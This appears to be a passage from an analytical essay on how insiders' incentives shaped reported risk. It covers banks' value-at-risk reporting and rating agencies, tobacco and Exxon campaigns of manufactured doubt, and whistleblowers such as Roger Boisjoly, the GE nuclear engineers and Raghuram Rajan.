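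The explanation may be innocent, because a bank with a poor model may lose money in a crisis, which lowers its equity, and then keep having exceptions. To distinguish this from a wish to save capital, Begley and colleagues looked at what happened near the point where the multiplier rises. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters could still finish the year with four and avoid the penalty. A bank that already had four would probably reach five even if it reported honestly, so it had less reason to be careful.

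Banks with four to eight recent exceptions averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The gap was similar close to the threshold, where banks with four to seven averaged 2.48 and banks with two or three averaged 0.50. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change so abruptly at that point, and they found no meaningful effect when they tested artificial thresholds at other points.

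This test is suggestive but rests on few cases, with only 24 of the 445 observations in the group just above the threshold. A run of exceptions is also a sign of a bad model. In the narrowest comparison, with 67 observations and controls for bank and quarter, the gap between banks above and below the threshold was no longer statistically significant for banks with average equity. But the link between low equity and later exceptions was still stronger above the threshold, as one would expect if banks were trying to save capital.

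The link was also strongest when the financial system was in the most danger. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions. When Begley and colleagues excluded the crisis (mid-2007 to the end of 2009) and kept their controls, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Banks may have understated their risk mainly when new capital was hardest to raise, or weak banks may have had the worst models in a crisis.

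The sums were moderate. In 2008 the capital charge for trading risk averaged $1.67 billion per bank, which was 4.1 percent of core capital but about half of the year's dividends. If that charge was 20 percent too low, the average bank was saving about 1 percent of its core capital.

### Choosing a lenient method

A bank can lower its VaR without falsifying anything, because the rules allow several methods. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, examined three of the choices that 17 large banks made between 2002 and 2019:

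| Choice | Reported VaR compared with the alternative |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation, which generates random scenarios, instead of other methods such as historical simulation | About 10% higher |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of calculating a ten-day VaR directly | About 13% higher |
| More than the required year of data instead of the minimum | About 50% higher |

Banks with low equity were on average about 30 percent less likely to make the cautious choices. The lenient choices had no economically significant effect on the chance of a penalty, because most banks had so few exceptions outside the crisis that a few more made no difference. A lenient method could therefore let a bank hold less capital for years with little added risk of a penalty.

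The 50 percent figure is the least reliable. Almost no bank changed the length of its data window, so Mariathasan and colleagues had to compare different banks, which may have differed in other ways. Banks with longer windows had about 38 percent more exceptions, although a higher VaR should produce fewer. Most of this difference comes from the crisis years, when longer windows contained more calm data from before the crisis.

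The newest version of *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) gives evidence that banks with a more lenient simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator. This counts against the explanation that their VaR was lower because they took less risk.

### Padding the trading results

Exceptions depend on the recorded loss as well as on the VaR. VaR estimates how much a bank could lose on the positions it holds at the end of the day, so a proper test compares it with the gain or loss on those same positions. If the VaR is $12 million and the positions lose $14 million, the bank has an exception. But if the bank adds $3 million in customer fees to the day's result, it records a loss of $11 million and no exception.

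Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, read the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for 2005–2008. Fewer than 6 percent of the banks said they excluded both fees and the profits from trading during the day. These banks averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, while banks that included both averaged 2.14. At the average bank, the difference could raise the multiplier from 3.0 to 3.5 and so raise the capital requirement for trading risk by about 17 percent.

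Counting fees and trading during the day does not always reduce a bank's exceptions. The Spanish bank La Caixa published its results with and without them. Including them reduced its exceptions from eight to three in 2007 but raised them from five to nine in 2008, because trading during the day had become so volatile.

The practice was also mostly legal. American regulators originally defined an exception using the padded results. When they proposed a cleaner definition in 2006, most leading US banks agreed that it made more sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome. Their defense of a convenient test they knew to be inferior is some evidence of self-interest, but it falls well short of deliberate deception.

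### Overstated risk in calm years

Banks had too few exceptions in ordinary years. If they had always wanted the lowest possible VaR, they would have had too many in those years as well. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) found that the VaR of six large American banks tended to be too high in 1998–2000. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) also found fewer exceptions than an accurate model should produce in normal markets. The 16 banks studied by Begley and colleagues had only about a seventh of the expected number in 2002–2006.

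This is strong evidence that banks did not constantly understate their risk, but the pattern has several possible causes. Frésard and colleagues think it arises partly because banks included fees in their trading results, which hid some of the losses. Begley and colleagues suggest that the penalties for exceptions encouraged banks that had few of them to be cautious. A well-capitalized bank gains little from reporting a low VaR and may prefer to avoid attention from supervisors.

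Much of this pattern would also appear if banks had modeled their risk honestly. A model that relies on recent data overstates risk when markets have become calmer and understates it when they suddenly become more volatile. In the data of Begley and colleagues, equity alone accounts for 9 percent of the variation in exceptions, and adding the quarter in which they occurred raises this to 35 percent. Shocks that surprised many banks at once therefore seem to explain much more of the failure in 2007–2009 than any one bank's shortage of capital. The incentive better explains why weaker banks did worse than others in the same quarter.

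### Ratings of mortgage securities

Many of the worst losses in the crisis came from mortgage securities, and investors relied heavily on credit rating agencies to judge how safe the securities were. A mortgage security pays investors from a pool of home loans. Its issuer divides it into tranches, and the lowest tranche takes the first losses. The top tranche can be safe even if the loans are poor, as long as not too many borrowers default together.

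Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 25 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 240,000. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a nationwide slump, in which each loan's chance of default is 30 percent instead of the 9 percent of normal times. The average loan is about as risky as before, but the top tranche's chance of a loss is now 1 in 24, about 10,000 times higher. The same kind of common-cause failure undermined the reactor calculations.

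The rating agencies underestimated the danger of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's model gave little weight to this possibility. Of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA, the top grade, in 2006, 83 percent were eventually downgraded.

The errors were larger for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which often repackaged the lower tranches of mortgage securities. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12 percent, but about 28 percent defaulted, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

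Ordinary mortgage securities did much better than their downgrades suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* that AAA-rated securities had lost an average of 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. A downgrade records a higher estimate of risk, and most of these tranches still repaid nearly all the money. The worst mistakes were therefore in the CDOs, whose safety depended most on the assumption that defaults would not happen at the same time.

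The issuer of a security chose the agency and paid for the rating, so a strict agency could lose business to a more generous one. There is some evidence that the agencies' judgment, as well as their models, favoured issuers. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its own main model implied. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades.

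Many people with no fee at stake made the same mistake about house prices as the rating agencies. The managers who packaged mortgages were buying second homes, and banks kept large amounts of top-rated CDOs on their own books. The agencies seem to have honestly misjudged a nationwide slump in their models, but their fees gave them a reason not to look for the error and to round their results up. Some insiders did see hidden tail risks building up in finance, including the economist Raghuram Rajan, who warned of them in 2005.

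### Market-risk rules in 2026

The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital requirements, although supervisors still use VaR to test the models. US regulators proposed the same change in March 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). Expected shortfall accounts for the size of losses beyond the threshold, but only if such losses appear in the data or the simulated scenarios. Mariathasan and colleagues note that it is even more sensitive than VaR to the amount of historical data.

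The American proposal would also make a standard formula the default. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a bank could use its own model only with supervisors' approval, and only for trading desks where the model is good enough. Mariathasan and colleagues found some support for requiring approval. About 60 percent of the 252 approved model changes they identified lowered capital requirements, but banks with low equity were no more likely than others to obtain such a change.

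The international rules also limit what a bank can gain from a lenient model, since its own calculation cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. The new rules halve the penalties for exceptions, a change Sizova (2021) criticises in *Banks' Next Top Model*. The Basel Committee also halved the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so five exceptions still raise it by about 13 percent. A bank could still roughly cancel that penalty by understating its risk by 12 percent.

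The Federal Reserve's board plans to vote on the final American rules on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter. The proposal would raise the threshold for the market-risk rules from $1 billion to $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, which would exempt some smaller trading businesses.

*The Basel endgame* (2026), an article by the software vendor ActiveViam, reports that Britain will introduce its new bank capital rules in January 2027 but has delayed the part on banks' own market-risk models until January 2028. The European Union has consulted on a temporary multiplier that would cancel the effect of the new market-risk rules on banks' capital for up to three years.

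## Tobacco and oil companies that knew more than they said

The mortgage managers who bought second homes seem to have been sincerely optimistic. But scientists at the cigarette manufacturers and the oil company Exxon understood the danger fairly well, while the companies told the public that nobody could be sure of it. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate campaign to make settled evidence of harm look uncertain. Smoking and global warming gradually harm very many people, so these companies had far more data than anyone has on reactor meltdowns.

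### The Frank Statement and its research committee

On 4 January 1954, most of the large American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in more than 400 newspapers. A few weeks earlier, researchers had reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. The companies replied that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not harmful, and that they would pay for research to settle the matter.

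At least one of the companies, R.J. Reynolds, already had contrary advice. Its chemist Claude Teague had surveyed the medical literature in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Some independent scientists still had doubts in 1954, so that year's advertisement was less plainly dishonest than the denials that continued after 1964, when the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

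The promised research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that internal documents show the companies created it for public relations. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". The companies' law firms also paid for studies of other influences on health, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets.

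In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" and called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Smokers who thought the experts disagreed could put off quitting, and legislators could wait for more research, even if they did not believe that cigarettes were safe.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. In August 2006, federal district judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had violated racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public. She found that they had known for at least 50 years that smoking causes disease and had denied it, and that they had also lied about addiction and second-hand smoke. She ordered them to publish corrections, but she could not make them hand over the $280 billion in past profits that the government wanted, because an appeals court had already ruled that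 out. The corrections began to appear in newspapers in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

### The response to Hirayama's study

The companies' method was to fund favourable studies, attack unfavourable ones, demand standards of proof that no study could meet, and take the dispute to the press. They did all four after 1981, when the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of non-smoking wives. Those married to heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of those married to non-smokers, and the risk rose with the amount the husband smoked.

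The main attack was that some of the wives secretly smoked. It was a reasonable objection, because smokers tend to marry smokers. Suppose that other people's smoke is harmless and that smoking multiplies a woman's own risk by 10. Suppose also that secret smokers make up 5 percent of the supposed non-smokers married to smokers, but only 1 percent of those married to non-smokers. The smokers' wives will still appear to have a higher risk:

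$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\times 10}{0.99 + 0.01\times 10} = \frac{1.45}{1.09} \approx 1.33$$

To produce a doubling of risk, about 13 percent of the smokers' wives would have to be secret smokers.

The companies then paid for a study to support the objection. Hong and Bero traced the study's history through 48 internal documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*. Two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, had applied to the industry-funded Center for Indoor Air Research. Philip Morris executives discussed using the centre as a "cover", but Philip Morris and five other companies eventually paid for the study directly. The industry's law firm, Covington and Burling, charged $30,000 to manage the project. Chris Proctor, the chief scientist at British American Tobacco, directed it behind the scenes.

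The companies thought only a Japanese study by Japanese investigators would be credible, and planned to keep the names of Proctor and Peter Lee, an industry consultant, off the publications. Yano and Kagawa were the only authors of the first draft, but from the third draft onwards Lee was the sole author. The published paper (1995) acknowledged Yano's help and money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", but did not disclose that a tobacco company's scientist had directed the work.

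The main finding was that urine tests contradicted 22 of 106 women who said they had never smoked. That alone would not overturn Hirayama's result, because secret smoking distorts the comparison only if it is more common among smokers' wives. Yano, who had kept the original data, later reported that Lee's analysis left out results that did not support the objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Lee disputed this. Before the study began, he had told the companies that collecting such data was about the most important thing left to do on the subject, so he may well have believed in the study.

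In the 1990s the tobacco industry tried to raise the standard of proof. Philip Morris lobbied European officials to disregard any hazard that less than doubled the risk of a disease. That rule would have excluded a hazard that raised a disease's annual deaths from 10,000 to 19,000. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16 percent, far below the proposed threshold. Small increases do deserve caution because bias can produce them, for example when smokers tell researchers they don't smoke, but researchers can test for a particular bias without discarding every small effect. Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks, who contributed a panel to Bero's chapter, knew of no European Union resolution that adopted the rule.

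The tobacco industry was also very active when the US Environmental Protection Agency invited comments on its draft assessment of second-hand smoke. Of the 107 submissions, 69 called the conclusions invalid, and 49 of those came from people affiliated with the industry. Some of the criticisms were valid and the agency improved its report, although Bero thinks the volume of comments probably delayed it.

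A study of 180 North American newspaper articles on second-hand smoke research from 1981 to 1995 found that 66 percent gave the impression that the matter was still controversial. More of the articles cited tobacco industry officials (52 percent) than independent scientists (46 percent). Reporters may simply have wanted a comment from each side, and the industry could exploit that habit without deceiving them about who was speaking.

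The companies had some private evidence that Hirayama was right. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany, where researchers found that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The company did not publish those results. Outsiders could therefore read the review articles in which nearly all industry-affiliated authors called passive smoking harmless, but could not see the experiments suggesting it was harmful.

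### Exxon's warming projections

Exxon's scientists warned its executives about global warming from 1977 onwards. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for temperature projections and found 16, in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners, and the other four reproduced outsiders' work.

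To score a projection's skill, Supran and colleagues compared its error with the error of a forecast that the temperature would not change:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the projection}}{\text{error of a no-change forecast}}$$

If a projection gives 0.25°C of warming per decade and the world warms by 0.20°C, the projection is off by 0.05°C and a no-change forecast is off by 0.20°C. The projection's error is a quarter as large, so its skill is 75 percent. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent, and the 12 of them from the company's own models averaged 72 percent. Eighteen academic and government projections averaged 69 percent.

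Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and the academic and government ones averaged 0.19°C. The world warmed by a little under 0.2°C per decade. Supran and colleagues found that between 63 and 83 percent of Exxon's projections agreed with the observed trend within the statistical uncertainty, depending on how they grouped the projections and whether they allowed for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases.

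The company's public statements were very different:

| Subject | Company scientists' estimate | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of models | Warming of about 0.20°C per decade | 1999: projections rest on "completely unproven" models or speculation |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (reports from 1979–1985) | 2004: too uncertain to determine the human role |
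| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | 1.3°C more warming (1982) | 2015: effect unknown because models "are not that good" |
| Global cooling | Carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years (1977) | 2001: people in the 1970s were concerned about cooling |
| Carbon that people could still emit from 2015 to 2100 while limiting warming to about 2°C | 251–716 billion tonnes (1982–2005) | None that Supran and colleagues knew of |

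A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. At the time, Exxon's own scientists did not expect anyone to detect human-caused warming until about 2000. If a company spokesman had said in 1990 that nobody had yet detected it, the statement would have been consistent with their advice. The same claim would have been harder to defend by 2004, because the forecast date had passed and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a human influence on climate in 1995.

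### ExxonMobil's reply and the limits of the study

ExxonMobil (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999) denies that it misled anyone. Its spokesman said that its understanding of climate science had developed along with that of the wider scientific community, according to the news story *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. Exxon's projections support this, since they were about as accurate as other scientists'. But the spokesman's reply is a poor defence of the company's public statements that the human role was too uncertain to determine, because most climate scientists no longer thought so by the 2000s.

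The company also won a trial in 2019, when a New York judge found no proof that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The case did not concern what the company had told the public about climate science.

ExxonMobil made more detailed objections to an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, which compared the company's documents with its newspaper advertisements. It objected, for example, that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. Many of the advertisements were Mobil's, and Mobil can't have misrepresented research that only Exxon had seen. This objection applies less to the 2023 study, because many of the statements it quotes came from ExxonMobil or its chief executives after the merger.

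The study has limits. A forecast of no change is easy to beat when temperatures are rising. The margin of 0.04°C applies to the average of the 16 projections, and implies that individual projections typically differed from that average by about 0.08°C. An executive who read one of them in 1982 could not have known it would prove accurate. Still, none of the company's scientists suggested there would be no human-caused warming.

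Eight of the 16 projections also appeared in published papers, so Exxon did not keep all of its climate research secret. The case against the company is that its public statements contradicted research it had paid for and partly published.

Supran and colleagues are not neutral either. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard funded the study. But they used an established scoring method and public documents, so others can check the results.

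### Lawsuits over climate deception

Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reports that the Massachusetts attorney general has filed previously undisclosed documents in court. Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, describes a 1992 paper on how thinner Arctic ice would affect Exxon's operations in the Beaufort Sea. The paper concluded that offshore drilling would become easier and cheaper if the ice changed as predicted. Regunberg campaigns against the oil industry and chose the most damaging examples, but a study of how warming would change the company's own costs is good evidence that some people at Exxon took the forecasts seriously.

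State and local governments have been suing oil companies over climate damage and deception for nine years. By September 2026, more than two dozen of these suits were pending and none had reached trial, according to *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (Climate Solutions News, 2026). Judges in Maryland and New Jersey dismissed similar suits in 2024 and 2025. On 2 November 2026, however, an Oregon judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss Multnomah County's suit for over $51 billion (Multnomah County, 2026). The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not decide whether they are true.

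Most of the suits now depend on a case from Boulder, Colorado, against ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor. The main question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) is whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions. The Justice Department has urged the court to dismiss the suit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservatives urge Supreme Court to quash lawsuit over climate change harms*.

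Eight justices heard the arguments on 5 October and appeared divided, as Ford reported in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (2026). The court should rule before July 2027, but it also asked whether it has jurisdiction, so it may not answer the main question. A complete victory for the companies could end many of the other suits before the companies have to produce their documents, but it would not settle whether they deceived anyone.

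### When private documents reveal the risk

Philip Morris's private files contained toxicity results that were better evidence of the hazard than anything the public had. Exxon's projections were about as good as those of university scientists, and anyone could have learned about the risk from scientific journals, so its files are mainly evidence of what the company knew when it made its public statements.

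Insiders are likely to have a sound private estimate of a risk when the harm is frequent or measurable and they have employed competent people to study it. Lung cancer and rising temperatures meet both conditions. The chance of losing a Space Shuttle or of a nationwide fall in house prices was much harder to measure, and insiders' private views of those risks were often as mistaken as their public ones. A reassuring private document, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's top-secret paper on nuclear weapons, is evidence that its author was sincere but may not be evidence that the risk was low.

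An alarming document deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest, but one memo is not enough evidence. If 1 percent of researchers would write an alarmed memo even about a harmless product, a company with 300 researchers has a 95 percent chance of having at least one such memo in its files for lawyers to find. Supran and colleagues avoided this problem as far as they could by including every projection in the documents they had.

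A company's files may also lack evidence of harm because the company chose not to investigate. In 1986 J. K. Wells, Brown & Williamson's corporate counsel, advised that the only way to keep useful evidence from plaintiffs was to get good lawyers and have the company's affiliates abroad "cease producing information" that could help a plaintiff's case. If a company follows such advice, the absence of alarming documents is not evidence that its product is safe.

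## Insiders who warned before outsiders did

Insiders often get the first evidence of a danger. An engineer who takes apart a used rocket booster can see burnt grease that outsiders may never hear about. Even if a company stops commissioning studies, as Brown & Williamson's lawyer advised, its staff will still notice when something goes wrong. Some insiders have raised the alarm even though it could hurt their employer or their field.

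Insiders who warn about a risk often lose more than they gain. Suppose an engineer sees a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that would cost $1 billion, and a warning has a 20 percent chance of preventing it. The warning is worth $20 million on average. If it costs the engineer $500,000 in future pay, the benefit is 40 times the cost, but other people get nearly all of the benefit.

Engineers learn to support their claims with data and to leave the final decision to managers. These professional norms stop weak objections from halting every project, but they also make it hard to warn of a danger that nobody has measured yet.

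Another job to go to makes speaking cheaper. However, people who leave lose their access to the data, and their less worried colleagues stay in charge. (Peurifoy stayed at Sandia and pressed for safer weapons from the inside.)

### Roger Boisjoly and the O-rings

In January 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, inspected the boosters from a Shuttle flight that had launched after unusually cold weather. Hot gas had leaked past the main O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly suspected the cold, because a cold ring is harder and springs back more slowly when the joint opens.

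Thiokol tested this idea in March. Engineers squeezed a ring between two plates, moved the plates slightly apart and timed how long the ring lost contact. The ring stayed in contact at 100 degrees Fahrenheit, but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75 degrees and for more than 10 minutes at 50. In flight, the leaks occurred within 0.6 seconds of ignition. The test supported Boisjoly's suspicion, but it could not show at what temperature a joint would fail, since most flights at around 75 degrees had come back undamaged. Boisjoly recounts in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

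On 31 July, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in a memo that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and asked for an official team to fix the problem. His boss endorsed the memo but stamped it "company private", so few people saw it. In October, Boisjoly sought help from about 130 experts at an engineering conference. NASA's Marshall center had ordered him not to tell them how urgent the problem was, and none of them offered help.

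The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA officials asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, and he could not.

Robert Lund, the vice president who had presented the recommendation, then changed his mind. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening had found itself trying to prove they would fail. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that this was impossible to prove, because five of the joints held.

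Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly later testified that managers have the right to decide once they have heard from their engineers. This norm is reasonable only if the objection reaches the people with the final say. Stanley Reinartz, the Shuttle project manager at Marshall, admitted that he had decided not to pass the objection on to them.

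Three weeks after the accident, Boisjoly and another engineer described the argument anonymously to the broadcaster NPR. According to NPR's *Remembering Roger Boisjoly*, the commission had not yet interviewed all the engineers involved. Boisjoly suffered from depression and severe headaches, some colleagues shunned him, and his lawsuits against Thiokol and NASA failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012), he also believed NASA had tried to blacklist him. He spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on ethics.

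Allan McDonald, who managed the booster project for Thiokol, refused to sign the launch recommendation and later told investigators about the dispute. An obituary describes his career as destroyed. But after members of Congress intervened, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, so outside support can reduce the harm insiders suffer for speaking out.

### The General Electric engineers

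On 2 February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division. They called in the press and began campaigning for a California ballot measure that would restrict new reactors. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission resigned around the same time, and a congressional committee invited all four to testify, according to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*.

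Their most specific warning concerned the Mark I, the containment system of many General Electric reactors. If a pipe broke, air and steam would rush into a pool of water meant to absorb the pressure. In 1975, while testing a newer design, General Electric found that this rush would put forces on the structure that the Mark I's designers had not considered, as the NRC's *Item A-7* confirms. Bridenbaugh, whose job included the safety of the Mark I, thought these forces could tear the containment apart.

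The plants' owners knew about the problem too and formed a group to study it. Bridenbaugh wanted some plants to shut down until the analysis was complete, but General Electric and the electricity companies refused, he told Today in 2011.

A company spokesman said the three had never mentioned "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power", according to Time's *The San Jose Three*. His statement does not contradict *In Memoriam*, an obituary by the allied campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, which reports that Bridenbaugh had pressed the company, the regulator and the plants' owners about this particular flaw.

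The engineers also made much broader claims. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called reactors and nuclear weapons a serious danger to all life on Earth. The Browns Ferry fire had shaken him, and plans to sell reactors abroad and India's nuclear test had upset all three engineers. These events were public, and designing control systems gave Minor no special knowledge of nuclear proliferation. Time magazine found no new arguments at the press conference. It also noted that all three belonged to a foundation, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards.

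Outside experts had criticised reactor safety before 1976, so these insiders were ahead of them only in warning about the containment, and later evidence supports that warning. The NRC required a reassessment of every Mark I, and General Electric strengthened the structures. But in 1986 Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, still had less confidence in the company's containments than in larger ones, according to ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011).

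Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had Mark I containments, and after the 2011 accident many news reports revived the story of the resignations. But Bridenbaugh believed that the flaws he had identified had been fixed there at considerable expense. He said the containment design had not directly caused the accident, although the Mark I was less forgiving than some others.

The three gave up well-paid careers without knowing how they would support their families. Bridenbaugh then started a firm that advised state governments on nuclear safety, so he could still sell his expertise outside the industry.

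### Raghuram Rajan's paper to central bankers

Raghuram Rajan was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund when he addressed central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 27 August 2005. The meeting was about the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who would soon retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that the growth of modern finance could, under some conditions, leave economies more exposed to turmoil that starts in the financial sector.

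Rajan argued that investment managers earn more when they outperform their competitors, so they have an incentive to take risks that investors cannot see. Tail risks are the easiest to hide because the losses are rare. Managers also copy one another, since few people lose their jobs for making the same mistake as everyone else. Rajan feared that many institutions would therefore suffer the same losses at once, and that banks might then stop lending to one another.

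Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, praised Raghuram G. Rajan's paper as stimulating but defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine". Kohn wrote in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) that Greenspan deeply believed in the benefits of private interest and technological change in a stable economy. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided.

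Lending between banks began to seize up in August 2007, two years after Rajan's speech. He had described much of how the crisis would spread, though he had not predicted when it would come or that American mortgages would start it.

Rajan is only partly an insider. He knew the financial system well, but his pay did not depend on selling mortgage securities, and he argued mostly from economic theory and published data. Bankers had far more information about their own positions but more incentive to think them safe. This suggests that independence can matter more than access to data, at least when the danger lies in the system as a whole.

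Rajan also suffered little for his warning beyond some harsh criticism from his peers. He presented the paper as his personal view, had a professorship at the University of Chicago to return to, and later became governor of India's central bank.

### The Berg letter and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into "recombinant DNA" and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried about this and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it.

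The biochemist Paul Berg chaired the academy's committee. Its 11 members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria or viruses that could spread it. They also called for a government advisory committee, an international meeting and caution with other animal DNA.

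The committee had no evidence that anybody had been harmed, and wrote that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Its members had little to gain from a pause, since Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had helped invent the technique and several others were using it in their laboratories.

Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to each experiment's estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

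Later evidence made the feared harm look small. The weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. US government researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. The government began to relax its rules in 1978, and recombinant DNA became a routine tool without causing any known epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it and dismissed the danger as imaginary. Cohen also argued in 1977 that the fears had little basis.

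Berg accepted that the group had overestimated the risk, but still thought that caution had been sensible when nobody had the data. The pause was not necessarily a mistake just because the fears in the letter turned out to be largely wrong. If the members had put the chance of a serious outbreak at 1 percent, and thought it would do 1,000 times as much harm as a seven-month delay, the pause would on average have prevented ten times as much harm as it caused, even with a 99 percent chance of preventing nothing.

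This argument is stronger for a short pause than for long-lasting restrictions. The pause covered only certain experiments and led to a meeting at which scientists reviewed the evidence. The rules that followed are easier to criticise because they lasted for years and covered much work that turned out to be harmless. Some critics have also argued that acting early served the scientists' interests by letting them write most of the rules themselves.

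The signatories suffered little for speaking out. They were prominent scientists acting together with the academy's support, and they asked their competitors to stop at the same time, so nobody who complied would fall behind. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known figures on who exposes wrongdoing concern fraud rather than catastrophic risk. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at American companies with at least $750 million in assets, all drawn from shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

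The company's own management or board revealed 64 of the frauds. These groups exposed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
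| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
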